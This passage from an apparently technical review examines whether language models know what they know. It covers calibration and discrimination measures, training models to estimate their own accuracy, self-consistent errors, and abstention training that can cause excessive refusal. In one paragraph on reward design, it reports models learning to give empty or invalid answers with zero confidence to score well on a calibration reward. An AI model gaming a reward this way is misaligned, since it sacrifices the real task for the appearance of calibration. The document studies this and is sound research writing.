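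A threshold can also be misplaced because a model favors one answer word regardless of the question. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, for example to "Is using the tool a mistake?" A bias toward "No" makes a model look reluctant to act under the original wording and eager under the reversed one. Averaging the two thresholds cancels this bias and gives the model's cut-off on the evidence, while half the difference between them gives the size of the bias. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance was a bias toward "No". Researchers could check self-reports the same way by asking both "Do you know the answer?" and "Are you unsure of the answer?"

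Even after this correction, a curve's position can have more than one cause. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* considers animals that judge the direction of a moving object against a moving background, which biases what they see. This bias shifts the psychometric curve, but a moved cut-off would shift it too. In a simulation, a learner with a built-in perceptual bias received rewards for reporting the true direction. After about 20 sessions, it had moved its cut-off to compensate, so its measured bias had vanished even though its perception was as biased as before. To separate the two causes, the experimenters mix in trials with a still background, which causes no perceptual bias. Any shift on those trials comes from the cut-off, so they can subtract it from the shift on the other trials.

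Training a language model on correct self-reports creates the same incentive to compensate. Suppose its internal evidence overstates its knowledge of history. Training on history questions could raise the cut-off for saying "I know", which would bring the curve back to the centre. If its evidence about chemistry was accurate, the higher cut-off would make it deny knowledge of chemistry that it has.

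### When reports come with a number

Many self-reports state a degree of confidence instead of "yes" or "no". A tester can turn them into decisions by letting the model abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines coverage as the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

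A more cautious threshold moves the model along the same curve of error rate against coverage. In the calculation, reporting only on the half of cases with the strongest evidence cuts the error rate from 14.8 to 2.2 per cent without any training. Better evidence lowers the curve. Halving the noise reduces the error rate at the same coverage to about 0.03 per cent. Doubling the spread of the states would lower the curve just as much, so this comparison works only if the mix of cases stays the same.

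A model has the ideal risk-coverage curve if it ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If such a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, it makes no errors up to 60 per cent coverage, and at 80 per cent coverage it is right on 60 of 80 answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall short of this ideal. The error rate at a given coverage depends on how the confidence scores rank the questions, so any rescaling that preserves the order, such as replacing every "90 per cent" with "70 per cent" and every "70 per cent" with "30 per cent", leaves the curve unchanged.

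Rescaling can still make the stated numbers far more accurate. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), shows how. Lower scores are better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives its standard decomposition by grouping cases according to the confidence stated. Suppose group *k* contains a share *w* of the cases, the stated confidence in it is *p* and the share of right answers is *q*. The average squared error within the group is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Adding up the groups and rearranging gives:

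Brier score = Σ *w*(*p* − *q*)² − Σ *w*(*q* − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)

Here *ȳ* is the overall share of right answers. The first sum is the calibration error, the gap between the stated confidence and the true success rate. Statisticians call it "reliability", although a high value is bad. The subtracted sum is resolution, which is large when the groups have very different success rates, because the reports then separate likely successes from likely failures. The last term depends only on *ȳ*.

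Suppose a language model gets 70 per cent of questions right when it reports 90 per cent confidence, and 30 per cent right when it reports 70 per cent confidence. It reports each confidence level on half of the questions. The table compares it with three alternatives that also get half of the questions right overall.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% and 70%; is right on 70% and 30% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
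| Same groups, rescaled to say 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Better evidence: says 90% and 10% and is right that often | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Rescaling removes the calibration error and improves the score by a third, but resolution stays at 0.04. The model has learned how often its answers are correct at each of its old confidence levels, but it is no better at telling which questions it can answer. A model that answers half the questions correctly and always reports 50 per cent confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

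Experiments on other prediction systems match the arithmetic. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), recalibration brought calibration error close to zero in each of three systems but left the loss from lumping different cases together essentially unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by the same number, greatly improved calibration in image classifiers but barely changed the shortfall from the ideal curve. Combining five separately trained networks reduced that shortfall the most, because it changed the order of the cases.

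Resolution also depends on the questions. Successes and failures are easier to separate when a test has more very easy and very hard questions, just as they are when the states are more spread out. The last term of the decomposition varies too, because datasets differ in their mix of outcomes, so *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares the parts of the Brier score only within a single dataset. It also fits a rising curve to the outcomes instead of choosing the groups by hand, although such a fit can make the model look better than it is when the sample is small.

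Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, also score calibration and discrimination separately. They measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Rescaling the confidence scores without changing their order can't change this probability. Fine-tuning improved both measures on new questions from the trained subjects while accuracy stayed about the same, so the models did more than rescale their old confidence scores.

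In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, 29 human volunteers received feedback on their confidence over eight sessions, while 32 others received feedback only on their decisions. The confidence training changed both how confident people were and how well their confidence separated right from wrong decisions. Their confidence shifted first, and this shift helped to explain the later improvement in separation, so an early shift in the boundary does not rule out a narrower margin later.

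### Measuring the behaviour again

None of these measures works if the tester scores the reports against outdated facts. In the example of noiseless reports and a moved boundary, every report agrees with the labels from before training. A tester who reused those labels would find no errors, although 11.8 per cent of the reports are now false. Re-elicitation avoids this by measuring the behaviour again after training and scoring the reports against the new results.

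The same reports can score differently against old and new behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict a measure of their own tendency to agree. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its behaviour before training but only 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 0.74 and 0.93, so scoring reports against old behaviour can also make them look less accurate than they are.

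Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to report whether removing part of an input, such as a hint about the answer, would change their response. They scored each report against both the original and the retrained model. Comparing the two scores shows which version of the model the reports describe. Only cases in which the two models behave differently can make the scores differ, so the test needs enough of those cases. They also report how often the two models behave alike, which measures the drift directly.

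Even with re-elicitation, self-reports may become more accurate because training has made the model's behaviour more typical of language models in general, and a model can predict typical behaviour without self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* controls for this with a forecast based on the average behaviour of other models. On a test of discriminatory decisions, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.218 after one kind of training. The forecast's correlation with Llama's behaviour rose by 0.126, which leaves a gain of 0.092 specific to Llama's reports.

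### A test protocol

A test for narrowing could combine these measures as follows:

1. Before training, place every case on a graded scale that does not depend on the self-reports. For knowledge, this could be how often the model gives the right answer when it has to choose. For a choice between A and B, it could be how often the model picks A in separate conversations.
2. Collect many reports at each level of the scale, especially near the boundary. Plot the error rate against the distance from the boundary, and estimate the cut-off, the slope and the rate of errors in clear cases.
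3. After training, measure the behaviour again, move each case to its new place on the scale and repeat step 2 with the same definition of "often wrong".
4. Repeat the comparison with subjects and question formats that the training did not include.
5. Run the same procedure on a control model that received equally long training with shuffled labels.

If training has narrowed the zone, the errors will be closer to the boundary after step 3 and the curve will be steeper. If it has only moved the cut-off, the errors will switch sides but the slope will stay the same. When the boundary has moved, the old and new positions of the cases will differ.

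The test needs a lot of data. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* simulated 100 choices at each of 19 levels on a scale from 0 to 1. With these 1,900 choices, the range of uncertainty around the threshold was 0.02 wide in one condition but 0.12 wide in another. A fine-tuning study with a few hundred questions, most of them far from the boundary, could easily fail to detect that the zone had halved.

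Step 4 is necessary because errors can move to other kinds of cases, as well as along one scale. Steyvers and colleagues found smaller gains in new subjects such as medicine and law. Models that had learned to state their confidence in one answer did not reliably get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right. If the zone narrows in trained subjects and widens in others, the average over all subjects could stay the same.

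A clinic cares about how many errors remain after its model abstains, but that number depends on the model's medical knowledge as well as its self-reports. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models whose confidence was more informative about their correctness gained more accuracy from abstaining on half of the questions, but their final accuracy depended mainly on their initial accuracy. Step 3 therefore has to track ordinary accuracy separately.

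### When training changes the scale

The protocol assumes that a distance of 0.5 means the same before and after training. Suppose fine-tuning doubles every lead in logits, along with the noise in the model's evidence about those leads. The unreliable zone would then appear to double in width, from 1.28 to 2.56, although it would contain the same questions. If fine-tuning halved both, the zone would seem to have narrowed. A scale based on the model's activations has the same weakness, because training can rearrange those activations.

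Health researchers face this difficulty when they ask patients to rate their own condition. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After the extreme pain of a kidney stone, the person rates the same back pain at 3. The paper calls this a response shift, defined as an observed change that is not fully explained by a change in the thing measured. People may also change how much weight they give to parts of a concept such as quality of life, or what they take the concept to mean.

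One remedy is to ask people afterwards to rate their earlier condition again, so that both ratings use the new standard. This depends on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember their earlier condition as worse than it was. Language model researchers have a better option because they can keep and run a copy of the model from before training. They can also train a separate reporter to describe this frozen copy, as Yax and colleagues did for accuracy estimates. Training then can't move the boundary or the scale of the behaviour, but the reports describe a different version of the model from the one making them.

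A difficulty scale set outside the model partly solves this problem for a model that reports on itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) plots a model's success against question difficulty and defines its ability as the difficulty level at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Training can't change the difficulty levels a tester has already assigned, but it can change how well they predict what the model knows. For instance, if training taught the model a few obscure subjects thoroughly, its true boundary would span many difficulty levels, and the measured zone would look wider than it is.

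A tester can reduce the risk by using two scales with different weaknesses, such as question difficulty and how often the model answers correctly, and checking whether the margin narrows on both. Rates and probabilities at least keep their units when logits grow or shrink. Reports of feelings are harder to test, because a rating of happiness has no agreed outside scale, and training on such ratings could change the state, the standard for a "7" and the meaning of "happy" at once.

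## What do models learn when trained to estimate their own accuracy?

Accuracy estimates are easier to check than ratings of happiness, because a tester can ask a language model the same question many times and count the right answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) turned such counts into training data in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question from a model with 52 billion weights. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output component to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question alone.

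On new trivia questions, discrimination was 0.86, meaning that an answerable question got a higher score than an unanswerable one in 86 per cent of pairs (chance would be 50 per cent). A model trained only on trivia also discriminated well in arithmetic (0.93), but its scores were badly calibrated. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training cut the Brier score for arithmetic from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, a test of filling in a missing word, the trivia-trained model gave nearly every question a low score, and discrimination was only 0.61, rising to 0.85 after the broader training. The problem in arithmetic was therefore mostly the level of the scores, while on LAMBADA the model was also poor at telling the questions apart.

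Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model was learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether it knows the answer itself. They compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average score was about 0.06 higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. The scores therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

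Researchers have since trained many models to estimate their own accuracy, using adapters, numbers written out in words, and reinforcement learning. Most of these studies measure how good the estimates become. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer also examined what the estimates track.

### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: about 12,000 academic questions from MMLU-Pro, about 120,000 medical questions from MedMCQA, and 120,000 arithmetic problems that they generated. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, which made five variants in all. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so that a slip in a long calculation could not explain a wrong estimate.

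To test the estimates on new material, they held back whole categories of questions from training. The medical test questions came from ophthalmology, physiology and dermatology, and the academic ones from computer science, history and philosophy. The arithmetic questions were multiplication by a one-digit number, which is much closer to the training problems than ophthalmology is to a field like surgery.

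They computed two quantities from the probabilities that a model gives to the options:

Accuracy = *p*(correct option)

Output consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

*M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If a model gives 0.97 to the correct option and 0.01 to each of three others, its accuracy is 0.97 and its output consistency is 0.88. If it gives the 0.97 to a wrong option instead, its accuracy falls to 0.01 but its output consistency stays at 0.88. If it gives all four options 0.25, its accuracy is 0.25 and its output consistency is 0. Computing accuracy requires knowing which option is correct, while computing output consistency uses only the model's probabilities.

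The estimate came from a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the network and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the probe and the adapters to reduce the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy. Because the original model was frozen, changes in its behaviour can't explain any improvement in the estimates.

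Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the held-back categories averaged 0.73, and it rose for every model and every set of questions. However, the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from a probe. Some of the gain may come from reading the activations directly, and a probe trained on the unmodified models would have been a fairer baseline. Still, the gain can't come from just lowering every estimate by the same amount to correct overconfidence, because that would leave the correlation unchanged.

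### What the trained estimates follow

In the medical results, Qwen3.5-9B's trained estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with output consistency. The single figure for accuracy hides a U-shaped pattern. The estimates were high for questions the model reliably got right, lower for those it got right some of the time, and high again for many it reliably got wrong. They also never fell below 25 per cent, the success rate of blind guessing, although the model's true accuracy was far lower on questions where it kept picking the same wrong option.

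Output consistency is still a useful substitute for accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B had an average accuracy of 57 per cent on these medical questions, so when it concentrated its probabilities on one option, that option was often correct. Consistency is a better substitute in more accurate models.

In arithmetic with four options, the pattern was reversed. The same model's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency. One explanation would be that models are simply better at judging their own arithmetic. To test this, Yax and colleagues ran every trained model on all five variants. They subtracted each model's correlation with output consistency from its correlation with accuracy, so that a positive result means that the estimates follow accuracy more closely:

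| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical questions | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical questions | All five variants | −0.13 |

Models' estimates tracked their accuracy in arithmetic only if the models had trained on arithmetic. In other subjects, the same models' estimates tracked how consistent their outputs were. The difference therefore seems to come from how similar the test questions are to the training questions.

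They checked this explanation on 38,581 individual test questions. A separate model converted each question into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar questions getting similar lists, and they measured each test question's average distance from the 100 nearest training questions. As this distance grew, the estimate tended to be closer to output consistency, relative to how close it was to accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The result also depends on how one particular model represents similarity.

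Models learned the two signals at different times. The correlation between their estimates and output consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Later, the estimates came to track accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical training questions, but they still tracked output consistency on the held-out subjects. At that stage, the models seem to have been learning how well they did on particular questions, which helped only with very similar ones.

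The probe read the same final activations from which the network computes its answer, so it might have picked up output consistency merely because of its position. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Qwen3.5-9B's medical estimates still followed output consistency (0.88) more closely than accuracy (0.76). But in arithmetic, estimates no longer followed accuracy more closely than output consistency, and the average correlation with accuracy over all models and questions fell to 0.55. A model can estimate how concentrated its answer will be well before it has finished computing that answer, but tracking accuracy seems to need the later layers.

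Yax and colleagues argue that a model has first-person knowledge of its output consistency, which it reads from its own state, but third-person knowledge of its accuracy, which it learns as an outsider would, by seeing how it does in a subject. The claim about accuracy is well supported, because anyone with the training data could learn the same track record. The claim about consistency needs a further test, since a model could also predict its consistency from a general sense of which questions are contested. The test is whether the model predicts its own consistency better than another model trained to predict the same thing, which would require privileged access.

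Kadavath and colleagues ran a test of this kind for accuracy. They trained each of their two models on both models' records of right and wrong answers. Both models achieved a discrimination of 0.863 on the first model's record. On the second model's record, the second model achieved 0.872 and the first 0.846. This is at best weak evidence of privileged access, and nobody ran the equivalent test on output consistency in the ten models.

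### Errors that a model makes consistently

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in a subject that its training did not cover. On 700 of them it picks the same option nearly every time, and it is right on 500 of these. On the other 300 its answers vary, and about a third are right. If the model has learned how often each pattern succeeds, it will report 71 per cent confidence on the first group and 33 per cent on the second. These reports are perfectly calibrated, and they separate likely successes from likely failures. But the 200 wrong answers in the first group get the same 71 per cent as the 500 right ones, so any confidence cut-off will either accept all 700 or reject them all.

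An unreliable zone around a boundary does not explain these errors. Suppose a model "knows" an answer if its accuracy is above 0.5. A question on which its accuracy is 0.01 is far below that boundary, and a small error is unlikely to move it across. Yet the model reports high confidence, because it bases its report on output consistency, and by that measure the question looks like those it answers most accurately. Williamson's argument about nearly identical cases does not predict such errors, and halving the noise in the model's reading of its own output consistency would not remove them.

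Training made the estimates much better evidence of accuracy on questions similar to the training questions. This should narrow the unreliable zone, although correlations alone do not give its width. On less similar questions, the estimates were better than the untrained percentages but still missed consistent errors. The experiment shows no sign that gains in one subject caused losses in another, as would happen if training moved the unreliable zone without changing its total width. But a user who saw only the excellent arithmetic results would expect too much of the same model's estimates in medicine.

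Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, since it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if a model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

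They then tried to detect both kinds of error in four models. One method, which checks whether repeated answers agree, discriminated well between right answers and ordinary errors on science questions from Llama 3.1 8B (0.88). On self-consistent errors it scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance. A small network trained on the model's activations did better:

| Discrimination on science questions | Ordinary errors | Self-consistent errors |
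|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Activations, trained on science | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Activations, trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Activations of two models, trained on science | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Activations of two models, trained on trivia | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The activations therefore contain some sign of self-consistent errors, but it is weaker than the sign of other errors and transfers less well to a new subject. This makes these errors harder to detect this way, though still possible.

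The last two rows use the activations of a second model that reads the first model's answer. The second model was larger, so it may simply have known more. But when Tan and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with a smaller Llama model, discrimination on self-consistent errors still rose slightly, from 0.825 to 0.845. Different models tend to be wrong about different things. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A clinic could therefore catch some of its model's confident mistakes by consulting a second model from another developer, but not by asking the first model again.

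### Training answers and confidence together

Training a separate estimator does not change the answers. Developers usually want one model that answers and states its confidence, and many use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a question and training makes the responses with higher rewards more probable. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and training gives the model no incentive to express doubt.

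Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward. The model reasons, gives an answer, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The same arithmetic as in the Brier decomposition gives an average reward of *p*² − (*q* − *p*)² for an answer with probability *p* of being right and stated confidence *q*. The first term grows with *p*, and the second is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence accurately. If that answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 when the model reports 30 per cent confidence and −0.27 when it reports 90 per cent.

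Both parts of the reward matter. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty answers with a confidence of 0, which are perfectly calibrated and useless. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, can have the same effect even alongside the reward for right answers. At a 30 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt would then earn −0.31 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. In a small guessing game, a model trained in this way gave invalid answers almost every time. (It did not do so on ordinary questions.)

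The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed paragraphs the model needed from many of the questions, to vary how uncertain it would be. Accuracy was similar with the Brier penalty (62 per cent) and with the baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning (63 per cent).

Discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. So the training improved both resolution and calibration on familiar questions. Across six unfamiliar tests, discrimination rose by almost as much, from 0.50 to 0.68, but the calibration error fell only from 0.46 to 0.21. The averages conceal large differences:

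| Test | Right answers | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (familiar) | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 45% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86% | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.55 | 0.16 |

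Among the unfamiliar tests, calibration was best on TriviaQA, where the model was right about as often as on HotpotQA. On CommonsenseQA it was right 91 per cent of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the calibration error of 0.30, and most of the error must come from underconfidence. By the same reasoning, most of the error on SimpleQA must come from overconfidence. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned the success rate of its training questions and adjusted too little when the difficulty changed. Rescaling its confidence would correct much of the problem on CommonsenseQA, where it ranked its answers well, but could not improve its ranking on GPQA, which was barely better than chance.

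Confidence that followed either accuracy or output consistency would give above-chance discrimination, so these figures don't show which one it followed. Unlike the models in Yax and colleagues' study, which gave estimates before answering, this model could examine its own reasoning for weak steps. Even so, on unfamiliar tests it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

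A lower calibration error can be almost no evidence of self-knowledge if successes are rare. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that acts step by step in a simulated household. Training reduced the model's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, while the success rate was 0.057. A model that always reported 0.475 would have a Brier score of about 0.23, and one that always reported 0.057 would score 0.05 without distinguishing any success from any failure. The study therefore uses discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, to show what the model learned beyond the success rate.

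### When discrimination fails to improve

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a reason why reinforcement learning may improve only calibration. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model states, and the strength of the update towards a value is proportional to the probability that the model states it. If a model states 0.3 once in a hundred responses, the update towards 0.3 has at most a hundredth of its full strength, however much better that value would score.

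They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three reward schemes, including the one from Damani and colleagues. During training, calibration error fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models had learned to shift between a few commonly used confidence values so that their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy.

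To give the models more values to try, Wang and colleagues added a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. If 60 per cent of the responses were right, a right one got a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They then chose equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model practised low confidence as often as high. The table gives averages over eight mathematical tests and eight tests of other kinds, with the reward from Damani and colleagues:

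| Training | Discrimination, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Discrimination, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

On the unfamiliar tests, the supervised stage alone cut the calibration error by almost half but made discrimination worse. Judged by calibration alone, self-knowledge would have seemed to improve. Adding reinforcement learning raised discrimination above its original level, though by much less than in mathematics.

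The third row seems to conflict with the decline in discrimination during training, but the mix of questions may explain this. Training discarded questions that the model got right on all eight attempts or wrong on all eight. If the declining figures come from the remaining questions, they describe borderline cases, whereas the final tests also include many clear ones. The model could then have become better at recognising clear successes and failures but no better at judging borderline cases. Plotting the errors against each question's success rate would test this explanation.

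Results also vary with the method. Wang and colleagues tested five reward schemes without the supervised stage. Four improved discrimination over the untrained model on both groups of tests, and one worsened it on both.

Another approach is to make the consistency of a model's answers a better guide to accuracy, instead of improving the model's reports. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* computes confidence from how far a model's repeated answers agree, and trains the model so that agreement goes with being right. In that 2026 comparison, it was the only method that improved both calibration and average discrimination in all three model families, ahead of the reward from Damani and colleagues. The training changes the answers themselves, making right answers more consistent and wrong ones more scattered, but it doesn't give the model any new way to notice an error that it still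 makes every time.

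## Does abstention training sharpen the line between known and unknown, or only move it?

When a model states a probability, its user decides which answers to trust. Abstention training moves that decision into the model by teaching it to answer some questions and reply "I don't know" to the rest. The training always sets a cut-off for when the model answers, whether or not it also gives the model better evidence about what it knows.

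The standard recipe goes back to *R-Tuning* (2023). A developer asks a model every question in a training set and sorts the questions by whether the model answered correctly. The developer then fine-tunes the model to give the correct answers to the "known" questions and to say "I don't know" to the "unknown" ones. The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer in both groups and adds a statement of certainty or uncertainty, but later studies usually copy the version with replaced answers. Models trained on replaced answers refused nearly all unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models seldom refused. That result alone is weak evidence that the models can tell what they know from what they don't, since a model that refused every question would score even higher.

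### Labels are least reliable at the boundary

Suppose a model knows an answer if it is right more than half the time, and the developer labels each question "known" or "unknown" based on a single sampled answer. A question with a success rate of 0.95 wrongly gets the label "unknown" 5 per cent of the time, but one with a success rate of 0.55 gets it 45 per cent of the time. Lucky guesses cause the opposite mistake for questions just below the 0.5 boundary. Always taking the model's most probable answer makes the labels repeatable, but typing errors in the questions could still reverse many of them.

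A training set has a limited number of borderline questions on any one subject, so the model partly learns labels that are wrong by chance. With enough examples these errors would average out, because most questions just inside the boundary still get the right label.

The boundary between known and unknown also moves during training. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B only on questions the model already answered correctly and with high certainty. The model also improved on 69 per cent of the questions it had previously got wrong more often than right. The standard recipe sets the labels before training, so some "I don't know" examples teach a model to deny knowledge it has since gained. The paper names this mismatch as a major cause of excessive refusal.

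### Training only on clear cases

*Purging the Gray Zone* proposes a method called GeoDe, which leaves borderline questions out of the training set. It starts with 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and sorts them by whether the model answers correctly. A linear probe then learns to predict the group from the model's activations at the last word of the question. If **x** is the list of activations, **w** the probe's weights and *b* a constant, the distance of a question from the probe's dividing line is:

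*d* = (**w** · **x** + *b*) / ‖**w**‖

The probe predicts a right answer when *d* is positive and a wrong one when *d* is negative. Near zero, in the "grey zone", it is barely better than chance. Among the tenth of questions closest to the line, its discrimination was below 0.6.

The method then computes *d* for the remaining 77,600 or so training questions and keeps the quarter furthest from the line on either side. Questions with a positive *d* keep their correct answers and those with a negative *d* get "I don't know", so the probe determines both which questions are used and how they are labeled.

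The tests score answering and abstaining separately. "Known" questions are those that the original model answered correctly:

Answering score = 2 × known questions answered correctly / (questions answered + known questions)

Abstaining score = 2 × unknown questions declined / (questions declined + unknown questions)

The table gives both scores, multiplied by 100, with the answering score first. All the models were trained on TriviaQA, so the other three tests are unfamiliar.

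| Test | Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | Llama3-8B, GeoDe | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3 / 71.6 | 80.9 / 73.7 | 75.8 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 77.4 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 47.0 / 78.1 | 54.0 / 78.4 | 50.3 / 70.5 | 54.3 / 71.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 69.9 / 58.2 | 81.9 / 58.5 | 86.5 / 45.1 | 81.8 / 47.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 14.6 / 96.1 | 18.4 / 94.8 | 12.6 / 63.6 | 13.0 / 67.3 |

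Both scores rose in six of the eight comparisons. The unreliable zone could have narrowed, but moving the cut-off can also raise both scores, because each score falls with both false claims to know and false denials. If a model is far too reluctant to answer, a lower cut-off removes many false denials and adds only a few false claims, so both scores go up.

The TriviaQA results for Llama3-8B fit that explanation. The original model answered 65.6 per cent of the test questions correctly. If neither kind of training made it forget any of those answers, the two scores determine how many known and unknown questions each trained model attempted. These shares then give each model's sensitivity, d′:

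| | Known questions answered | Unknown questions answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | 66% | 8% | 1.83 |
| Llama3-8B, GeoDe | 71% | 10% | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 71% | 21% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 72% | 15% | 1.60 |

On this calculation, Llama3-8B became more willing to answer but hardly any better at telling known questions from unknown ones. Lowering the R-Tuning model's cut-off alone would have raised its scores to about 80.6 and 73.4, close to the GeoDe results. This estimate depends on the assumption about forgetting. If each trained model had lost answers to 3 per cent of all the test questions, d′ would have risen from 1.59 to 1.71. The gain in sensitivity is clearer for Qwen3-8B, because the GeoDe model answered fewer unknown questions without answering fewer known ones.

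Better sensitivity could mean a narrower zone of uncertainty around the boundary or just fewer mistakes in clear cases. Only a plot of the trained model's errors against distance from the boundary would show which. *Purging the Gray Zone* gives such a plot only for the probe, on the training data. It also scores abstention by what the model knew before fine-tuning, so if the model declines a question it has since learned to answer, that counts as correct.

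In the paper's further experiments, training Qwen3-8B on the quarter of questions nearest the line gave an overall score (the harmonic mean of the other two) of 73.2, compared with 77.6 for the furthest quarter. R-Tuning on randomly chosen questions scored 75.0. Keeping only questions that the model got right ten times out of ten or wrong ten times out of ten raised this to 76.2, about half of the improvement, without a probe. So clean labels help, but the mix of examples matters too. With the training set fixed at 20,000 examples, a larger share of answered examples made the models give more right answers and more wrong ones. GeoDe does not hold this share constant, so filtering by distance may shift the cut-off as well as clean the labels.

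In a test where the model answered from supplied passages, the shift went the other way. GeoDe made the model more cautious than R-Tuning did, but not noticeably more reliable when it answered. The GeoDe model answered 51.5 per cent of the questions correctly and 9.2 per cent incorrectly, while the R-Tuning model answered 61.0 per cent correctly and 11.8 per cent incorrectly. Both were right in about 84 or 85 per cent of the answers they gave.

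### Setting the price of a wrong "I don't know"

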